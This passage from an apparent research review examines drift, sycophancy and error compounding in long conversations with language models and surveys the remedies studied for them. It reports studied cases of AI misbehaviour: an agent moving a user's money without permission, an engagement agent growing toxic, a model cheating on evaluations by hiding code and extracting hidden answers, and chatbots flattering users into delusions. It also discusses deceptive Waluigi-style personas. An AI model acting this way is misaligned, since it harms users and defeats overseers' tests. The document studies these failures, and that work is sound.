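| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after web research, so it can't have been choosing those answers at random. Its answers to the contested dilemmas may have been much less stable to begin with.

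For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers also varied the length of the exchange from two to ten rounds. The models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds and then stabilised, but in the same conversations their actions kept changing through the tenth round. To measure actions, the researchers had a model make a decision, such as ruling on the performance as a city official, and asked another model which side the decision favoured.

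### Conversations that change a model's persona

Developers train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, but a model can slip out of that role without anyone asking it to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tracked this using activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it handles text. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual role.

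Three stronger models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each topic. The tested models drifted slightly during coding and writing help but stayed within their normal range. They drifted much further when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI systems are conscious. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

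Single messages had similar effects. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its usual role. Messages in which the user disclosed distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded to know what its experience felt like tended to move it away from that role, as did requests to write in a particular author's voice.

A numerical summary of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, little deviation would carry over directly from one reply to the next. The evidence doesn't fully establish this, because consecutive messages in a conversation resemble each other. Predicting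 each position from both the latest message and the previous position would give a better estimate of the carry-over.

Leaving the assistant role doesn't always lead to harm. The researchers had models play a character for one turn and then asked them harmful questions. Models that had moved further from the assistant role gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant role, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

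In one of the longer conversations, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening an AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B told the user they were a pioneer. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, and the model responded more cautiously. Since the user messages were identical, the model's internal state must have contributed to the original replies.

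The users here were simulated too, and none of the tested models was a leading commercial system or generated reasoning before answering. The averages for later turns include only the conversations that lasted that long. The results show which subjects produce drift, but not how large it would be after 50 or 100 turns.

### Length, content and persuasion

These experiments all lengthen the conversation, but length alone explains little of the drift. The models stayed close to their usual role in coding conversations, even when those ran for as many turns as emotional ones.

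The reading experiment supports the same conclusion. Geng and colleagues capped each text at 80,000 words. Reading Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* changed 2% of GPT-5's political answers, while reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, changed 31%. Both texts are long and conservative, but only *Mandate* deals directly with current US policy. Progressive books generally had less effect, probably because the models already leaned progressive.

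When the text was conservative, increasing the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens led to more changes in opinion. But a longer excerpt also contains more arguments, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. Isolating it would require putting the same amount of unrelated text before the question. In Serval's ledger task, irrelevant text was enough to disrupt a running count, so length or distraction can cause errors by itself. That result doesn't show that either one changes opinions in the same way.

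Geng and colleagues tested which part of a book changed the answers. On ten political topics, they replaced the 10 to 200 sentences closest to each topic with a placeholder. After reading the edited conservative books, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed 77% of its answers when given only the ten closest sentences, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book seems to be enough to change most answers. Their method also selects sentences by similarity of meaning, which may leave many of the book's arguments in place.

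The ten-sentence result is more informative about the effect of length, because a shift this large after so little text can't come from slow accumulation over a long context.

Persuasion appears to change models' answers more than reading does. GPT-5 changed about four times as many answers after a debate as after a book, but part of the gap may come from the questions, since the debates were about contested dilemmas and the books were about politics. Models also differ in which kind of persuasion changes their answers more. When the other side set out to persuade it with facts, instead of debating freely, GPT-5 changed its answer more often, DeepSeek V3.1 less often, and GPT-OSS-120B equally often.

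### Personas that might reinforce themselves

Some forum writers expect a more dramatic kind of drift, in which a persona gets stuck. The best-known version is the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. *the waluigi effect mega post* by Cleo Nardo proposes that a model trained or told to play a good character also learns what the opposite character would be like. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, offers several reasons why the opposite character might be easy to bring out. For instance, stories often pair a hero with a villain, and a rule against discussing something suggests that people want to discuss it.

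The reply separates this from a stronger claim, which it calls the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture, that the bad character is an attractor, a state that conversations fall into and don't leave. *llm evil waligui* (2023) restates the argument. Good behaviour never rules out a deceitful character, who could be imitating a good one, but a single act that a good character would never commit does rule out the good character. Over a long conversation, the model should therefore end up playing the bad character.

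A commenter under the original post doubted that this would hold for an ideal predictor, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to the character being secretly deceitful, and a deceitful character would behave well on 95% of turns. After 50 turns of good behaviour, that probability drops to 0.08%, because a deceitful character would probably have slipped by then. If the model generates text from these probabilities, deceit eventually comes out in 1% of conversations, where the asymmetry makes the collapse permanent. It never comes out in the rest, however long they last.

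The conjecture requires characters who change partway through, as in stories with a twist. If a good character has a 0.5% chance of becoming bad on each turn and never changes back, 39% of conversations will have a bad character after 100 turns. If a bad character also has a 5% chance per turn of returning to good behaviour, that share levels off at about 9%. The dispute is therefore about whether models return to good behaviour after they drift.

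In one test by Lu and colleagues, the user told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from its assistant role. A series of ordinary questions about how to do research or invest then brought it back into the normal range. The model had consistently answered harmful requests before these questions, but it refused the next one, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. This is a single conversation, and the other half of the runs show that the return wasn't complete. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't leave a drifted state.

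The direction of drift doesn't fit the Waluigi effect well either. Llama 2 took on its partner's instruction, which was usually unrelated to its own rather than opposite to it. The models in emotional conversations became too devoted to the user, which is closer to exaggerated helpfulness than to the opposite of helpfulness.

There is only weak evidence that a persona could also reinforce itself for the better, with past good behaviour making more of it likely. Llama 2's context included its own earlier replies, many of which followed its instruction, but it still followed the instruction less over time. GPT-5 defended its original answer throughout the debates but still switched more than half the time. In both cases, the other speaker's text influenced the model more than the model's own text did.

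The strongest candidate for a self-reinforcing state appears when a model talks to a copy of itself. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude, left to converse freely, tend to drift toward discussing consciousness and then toward expressing spiritual bliss and gratitude. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a commentary, attributes this to Claude's training as a friendly, compassionate and curious character, which gave it slightly "hippie" leanings that each reply can amplify. Anthropic reported that even in automated tests where models had specific tasks, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns.

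If two copies of a model talk to each other and each replies with 1.05 times the warmth it receives, every round of two replies multiplies the warmth by about 1.10, and it grows until the language can't get any more ecstatic. If a person replaces one copy and returns only 0.6 times the warmth they receive, each round multiplies the warmth by 0.63, and it fades.

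## How users change in response to the model

A user who returns less warmth than they receive slows the loop down, but users can also speed it up. When a reply changes what a user believes, the user's next message reflects the new belief, and the model treats it as the user's own view.

### Four turns of a conversation

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot about a colleague called Dan. In this invented exchange, both sides add something at every turn.

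| Turn | What the user adds | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan left her off a meeting invitation, and she wonders whether he meant to | Being left out hurts, and she should trust her instincts |
| 2 | Dan also didn't answer an email last week | The two incidents form a pattern |
| 3 | "Given the pattern", should she complain? | A draft complaint about Dan "excluding" her |
| 4 | How can she prove that Dan is excluding her? | A list of evidence to collect |

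By turn four, the conversation still contains only two facts about Dan. The model introduced the idea of a pattern, but the user repeated it, so the model now treats it as new evidence from her account. She may likewise take the draft complaint as a second opinion, although the model based it on what she wrote.

The loop can break at any turn. If the user remembers that Dan was on holiday last week, the unanswered email no longer counts against him. The model could also break the loop by asking whether anyone else was missing from the invitation. How far the suspicion grows depends on how readily the model agrees and how much its agreement influences her.

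### How context makes models more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Most tests of it use one or two messages. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State tested it after two weeks of everyday use. They gave 38 US college students a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini and asked them to use it as they would any other. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

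The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for personal advice. They adapted ten scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided the person was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. In another condition, the models received a short profile of the student instead of the conversation, much like the memory features of commercial chatbots.

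The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model had the conversation or the profile as context.

| Model | No context | With conversation | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
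| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

For three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference.

Some models became more agreeable even when the context had nothing to do with the user. Artificial conversations about facts and writing tasks raised their rate of agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers had to discard the 38% of students' conversations and 55% of artificial ones that made the model produce gibberish.

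Jain and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from mirroring, in which a model adopts the user's point of view without necessarily telling them they are right, such as by explaining tax policy from a conservative angle to a conservative user. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation did not by itself make a significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. Mirroring therefore required information about the user, which was not always needed for agreement to rise.

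The experiment compared models with and without context, so it can't show whether sycophancy keeps rising from week to week. It also measured the models' replies rather than what the students came to believe.

### How agreement affects people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two experiments on how sycophantic chatbots affect users. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. People also rated agreeable chatbots more highly, which gives them a reason to return to the chatbots that distort their judgment most.

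Batista and Griffiths tested a subtler effect by having 557 people play a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel more confident, even though that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2-8-14 instead would rule the guess out.

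| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No special method, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one explicitly told to flatter them did. The instruction to flatter didn't lower people's success rate further, so the choice of examples seems to have done more harm here than praise did. The game lasted only three rounds and didn't involve people's own lives, which limits what we can infer from it about strongly held beliefs.

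Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a model of a rational user who treats the chatbot's examples as independent evidence. Suppose she gives rule X a 60% probability and rule Y 40%, and names one of them with those probabilities. The chatbot then shows an example typical of the rule she named 80% of the time, and of the other rule 20% of the time. An example typical of X raises her confidence in X to 86%, while one typical of Y lowers it to 27%. Her confidence in X averaged over all cases is still 60%, so a large group of such users would learn nothing on average, but individuals would tend to become surer of whichever rule they named.

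### Conditions for a belief spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a longer conversation about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each of which favours the truth with a probability of 60%.
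3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of the facts. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports her opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. Starting from 50%, she passes 99% confidence once one side has 12 more claims than the other.

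These settings imply a condition for runaway belief. Take a user who is already almost certain of the false view. A sycophantic reply always confirms it, while an impartial reply confirms it 40% of the time and contradicts it 60% of the time. On average, her belief keeps moving in the wrong direction if

π − 0.2 · (1 − π) > 0

which means that π is above one sixth, or about 17%. Below that level, the facts eventually win.

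In simulations of 100 rounds, the share of users who reached 99% confidence in the false view rose from almost zero with an impartial chatbot to half with a fully sycophantic one. Even at π = 10%, the share was higher than with an impartial chatbot. This is compatible with the threshold of one sixth because the share includes users who reached 99% but later recovered.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could only state true facts but chose the most flattering one. With two facts to choose from, it can find one that supports the false view 64% of the time. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 42%. Accuracy therefore makes spirals rarer but doesn't prevent them, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which facts to state.

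A user who was warned about possible sycophancy and estimated π as she went along was also much less likely to spiral. She remained most vulnerable to moderately sycophantic chatbots, because extreme ones were easy to detect. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that made facts up.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the chatbot's influence. But this reasoner gets all her evidence from the chatbot. A less rational person who also asks a doctor might end up with a more accurate belief.

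*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user's belief as having two stable states, one of them delusional. Beyond a critical threshold, sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial leaning, but strong enough outside evidence can switch the belief back. The threshold for real people is unknown. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in GPT-4o-mini's replies, and vice versa. Because the users were also simulated, this is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people.

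### Real conversations that went wrong

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs totalling more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One user believed he had discovered new results in maths and physics, then tried to start a church. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers can't tell whether these topics prolonged the conversations or resulted from heavy use.

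In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 users to estimate who influenced whom. They had a language model mark each message that endorsed a delusion, and it marked 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'. In their statistical model, every such message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. They measured the strength of this effect in log-odds, so a value of 1.09 means that the odds of another delusional message are about three times as high.

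| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but that influence faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going. These results suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its own past replies may matter more than sycophancy, which gets most of the blame in public debate.

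The half-lives also indicate that, in this model, a chatbot's influence on itself can't grow without limit. About 76% of that influence survives each turn, so if every reply endorsed a delusion, the accumulated influence would level off at roughly four times that of the latest reply. This is still enough to sustain a delusion for a long time.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots affected users at all by removing that influence from their model, which then fitted the logs significantly worse. This shows that chatbots' messages help to predict what users write next, but not that they cause it. A bad night's sleep could make a user's messages more delusional for hours, and if the chatbot's replies became more delusional in response, they would help to predict the user's later messages without causing them. The labels could also exaggerate the influence. The labelling model read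 the three preceding messages along with each one, so it may have labelled an ambiguous message as delusional because of what came before it.

A more basic limitation is that the samples can show how a spiral unfolds but not how often one happens. The researchers recruited people who felt harmed, many through a support group called the Human Line Project, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The samples therefore leave out people who had the same kind of conversation without feeling harmed.

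Clinical reports have similar problems. Moore and colleagues mention a detailed study of one patient and a review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many reported cases involve existing mental health conditions, which could have led to delusions without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe an exception, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, but nobody knows how many other users had similar experiences.

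Developers have responded with new safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathetic, direct people to services such as crisis hotlines, and send some conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to hurt someone. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids giving a harmful reply and whether it can recover after giving one.

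### When users push back

A model that gives in easily is also easy to correct. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave in to objections to their answers on maths and medical questions in 58.2% of cases. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The researchers wrote the objections, so the figures show that correction can work but don't measure how often users attempt it.

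Users also differ in how they react to flattery. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, as they would a human yes-man, while others accepted or even liked the sycophancy. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling for a time. Noticing the flattery is therefore not always enough to stop the spiral, although many of the people who donated their logs eventually recognised that the conversations had harmed them.

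### Feedback from the outside world

The loop can form even when no user replies to the model. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) studies models that act on the world and then read the results. In one example, an agent tries to increase engagement on Twitter by repeatedly reading its earlier posts and rewriting them to attract more attention. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic.

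In another example, an agent has to pay a bill but receives an error message because the account is short of money. That message leads the agent to complete the task on a later attempt by moving money from another account without the user's permission.

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model, with its weights fixed, pursues a goal more effectively with each round of feedback but also causes more harm. A single-round test would miss the problem because the first output may be harmless. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

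This loop also differs from a simple build-up of errors because the Twitter agent keeps improving on the measure it was given. The mismatch is between that measure and what the agent's owner would accept, so better feedback about engagement would only widen the mismatch.

### Alignment drift as a proposal

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, May 2026) gives a broader account of how long conversations go wrong, but it contains no measurements. It distinguishes the literal meaning of a message (signal A) from what the system infers from the context (signal B). "I'm tired" literally means that the user is fatigued, but after weeks of conversation the system might infer that the user wants encouragement to finish a report.

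Each reply contains such inferences and stays in the context, where it affects the next inference. Yao argues that the system therefore relies more and more on its earlier interpretations and less on the current message. Meanwhile, the user may feel increasingly understood. Yao describes three stages:

- At low alignment, users correct the system often and reveal little about themselves.
- At high alignment, they correct it less and trust it more.
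- In the critical stage, corrections stop working. The system may even treat an objection as a sign that the user wants to continue.

In the paper's main example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to write a report. The system replies that the user is still there, arguing, and the user eventually gives in and writes it.

Text can stay in a model's context and lose its influence. Serval's reminders corrected a wrong count that was still in the history, and ordinary questions brought Qwen 3 32B back towards its assistant role. These results are evidence against Yao's boldest claim, that drift can slow down but never reverse while a conversation continues because corrected mistakes remain in the context.

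Yao cites Chandra and colleagues' simulations as evidence that drift occurs even with a perfectly rational user, but the simulations show a different kind of drift. Yao uses the term for replies that depend less and less on the user's latest message. In the simulations, the chatbot responds directly to the user's latest statement, and the user's belief changes. The idea that corrections eventually fail is easier to test, because researchers could insert the same correction early and late in long conversations and compare how often it works.

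### The slower loop between model versions

A user's changed beliefs can also outlast the conversation by entering the training data for the next version, whose weights will differ. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes this slower loop with a model in which one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes their own noisy measurements, and the system learns from people's stated beliefs and reports back a combined view. People treat this view as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If the system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false belief when

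(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

In a group of 100 people with both weights at 0.09, multiplying the number of people by the two weights gives 0.81, and the group finds the truth, but raising both weights to 0.11 gives 1.21, and the group becomes certain of something false. With only one person, at least one side would have to give the other's belief more weight than its own for a false belief to lock in. A large group can therefore lock in a false belief even when nobody trusts the system very much. According to the paper, however, people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

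The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano and let them consult an authority that summarised the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The same model simulated both the people and the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

The paper's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Across all subjects, it fell in both groups.

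They also looked for changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version. By their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. This timing suggests that the new versions contributed to the change. It doesn't show that they had learned from users' earlier messages, because new versions also have different abilities, which may attract different uses.

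A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the effect was just due to different people joining. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not. The researchers suggest that diversity may have increased elsewhere in the data because people found more varied uses for the models.

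## What limits compounding in practice

In the loop formula, each turn keeps a share g of the old deviation and adds new mismatch m. Developers can lower m by making mistakes rarer, or lower g by making it easier for the model to recover from earlier ones. With g at 0.9 and m at 1, the deviation levels off at 10. Halving m lowers that limit to 5, and so does reducing g to 0.8.

### Training on the model's own output

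Pretraining text rarely shows how to recover from the mistakes that a particular model makes. Imitation learning has had a remedy since 2011, when Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels along with the expert's original demonstrations. A self-driving car trained this way has examples of steering back after drifting to the edge of the road. The drawback is that an expert has to label many unusual situations.

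Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, applied a similar idea to text but had no expert. It replaces some of the human tokens in the training context with the model's own, but the target is still the next token of the human text. Suppose the human text reads "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", and the model has put "Lyon" in place of "Paris". Training still pushes the model to continue with "which lies on the Seine". The model sees its own mistakes during training but learns to continue as if it hadn't made them.

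Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring what the model itself writes after a mistake. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem. Sixty contain no errors. The other 40 contain a wrong step, but in eight of them the model notices the error and still reaches the right answer. Training makes the 68 successful attempts more likely, so after a wrong step it favours what the model did in those eight attempts over what it did in the other 32. These eight provide the examples of recovery that pretraining lacks, and they start from the model's own errors. If none of the 40 had recovered, training could only have taught the model to avoid the wrong step.

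On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. The model writes a text, a stronger model assigns probabilities to each next token, and the first model trains to match them. This is close to DAgger, with the stronger model as the expert. It can fail if the stronger model also accepts a mistake in the text, as many reasoning models did when Cheng and colleagues gave them wrong drafts.

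*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to erase text during reinforcement learning. The system generates an answer in segments and measures the model's uncertainty in each, using the entropy of its token probabilities. If a segment is much more uncertain than the corresponding segments of other attempts, the system deletes it and tries again from the same point. The threshold for deletion rises each time, and after a fixed number of deletions the system keeps the next attempt regardless of its uncertainty.

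Two small Qwen3 models were trained on about 51,000 maths problems and tested on seven sets of other problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows average accuracy across the seven sets.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| Best of the four rival methods, including GRPO | 53.4% | 56.0% |
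| With erasing | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Reinforcement learning of any kind produced most of the improvement, and erasing added two or three points. The paper claims a 6.5% gain over the previous best method for the larger model. That is a relative gain, and it matches the comparison with SAPO. The strongest competing method at that size was DAPO, and the relative gain over it is 4.3%.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the models recovered more often, because they may have made fewer mistakes. Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of error. A model can be very confident in the false claim that 9677 equals 13 × 745, and a system that checks only for uncertainty would leave that claim in place.

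### Outside checks

A check from outside the model can catch confident mistakes. Tests run a program and compare its output with the expected result, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and a search tool may return a page that contradicts the model.

Suppose 1% of a model's steps are wrong, and a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps without rejecting any right ones. If the model retries each rejected step until one passes, about 0.1% of the accepted steps are wrong. By LeCun's formula, this makes the half-life about ten times as long. The probability that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially, because the errors the checker misses stay in the text. If later checks let the model repair those errors, the process behaves more like Miranda's chain with recovery.

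A checker only checks what someone has specified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one the user meant. Tool feedback can even make matters worse, as when an agent read an error message about an insufficient balance and moved money without permission.

Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of its prompts may affect how often the model cheats. If a model can manipulate a test used in reinforcement learning, the training would reward the manipulation.

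### A million steps with voting

Without a checker, a system can ask for several answers to the same question and accept the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary placement and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. Six disks take 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575.

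"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" describes a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a separate model call for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The model is never given the rest of its earlier output, so a long record of mistakes can't build up in its context. But a wrong position would pass to the next call and spoil the rest of the solution, so the system collects several answers for each move and accepts one only when it leads every other by a set number of votes.

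If each answer is correct with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Wrong answers | No voting | 2 votes ahead | 3 votes ahead | 4 votes ahead | 8 votes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
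| 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 97.6% |

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length before answering. It made an error in roughly one in 1,000 answers of normal length. With a margin of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

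The required vote margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra votes per move. But the method depends on small steps, because with a 1% error rate per move, an answer that covers 1,000 moves is entirely correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting on such answers would take too many samples to be practical.

Several other conditions made voting work. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move had exactly one right answer, and the system could compare answers character by character. The model was right far more than half the time, and its errors were largely independent, so the same mistake rarely received several votes.

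To check whether errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move with an error in both runs. However, the test could have missed a fair amount of repetition because, at one error per 1,000 moves, each run contained only about ten errors.

Move 10,241 of the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting, and the model made the same mistake in both wrong answers that the paper reproduces. The position lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model took the first disk on a list, number 14, to be the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers differed only in where they listed disk 13 in the new position, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If they had matched, their votes would have been added together against the correct answer.

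The system reduced repeated errors by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of answers beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. When a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, more moves had errors in both of their first two votes.

The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, so the experiment tests whether the model can keep carrying out steps correctly rather than whether it can work out a solution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also had to break each problem into parts itself. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

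### Restarts and summaries

The million-step system in effect restarts the conversation at every move and carries over a complete summary of the puzzle. People can do something similar by opening a new conversation and listing everything they want. This removes the model's old attempts from the context, along with any assumptions the model was still building on. This is why, in Laban and colleagues' experiment, the same list of requirements worked better in a fresh conversation than at the end of an old one. Reminders within a conversation are less disruptive, but they had mixed results in the experiments on drift.

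A restart helps only if the user knows what to list. Many systems instead summarise the conversation automatically, and the model usually writes the summary. Suppose the chatbot has misunderstood the physiotherapist and writes that "the user schedules patients every two weeks". The summary omits her own word, "biweekly", which was the only sign of the ambiguity, so the mistake now looks like something she said.

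If each summary has a 5% chance of recording a new mistake this way, ten successive summaries have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Voting protects the disk positions from such mistakes, but a chat has no equally simple test of whether a summary is right.

One safeguard is to keep the user's messages word for word and shorten only the model's replies, which often worked well in Huang and colleagues' tests. This takes up more space than a full summary, and it doesn't repair mistakes that have already had effects outside the conversation, such as a booking at the wrong venue.

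### Memory and weight updates

Starting over also discards what the model has learned about the user, but memory can preserve it. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* describes three ways to give a model memory. A system can manage the context, for example by summarizing the current task. It can store past exchanges and retrieve the relevant ones later, or it can fine-tune the model, which changes the weights.

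Memory reduces new mismatch in later conversations. If the system has stored the physiotherapist's definition of "biweekly", the model can use it from the first turn, much as the agents in *Learning on the Job* used their stored lessons. But the system may retrieve the wrong note or keep one for too long. If the physiotherapist moves to a clinic where "biweekly" means every two weeks, her old definition causes a misunderstanding.

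Starting a new conversation without memory limits compounding because none of the old deviation carries over. Memory removes this limit, since a stored mistake returns at the first turn of every new chat. Stored information can also make a model more agreeable, as user profiles did for some models in an experiment by Jain and colleagues.

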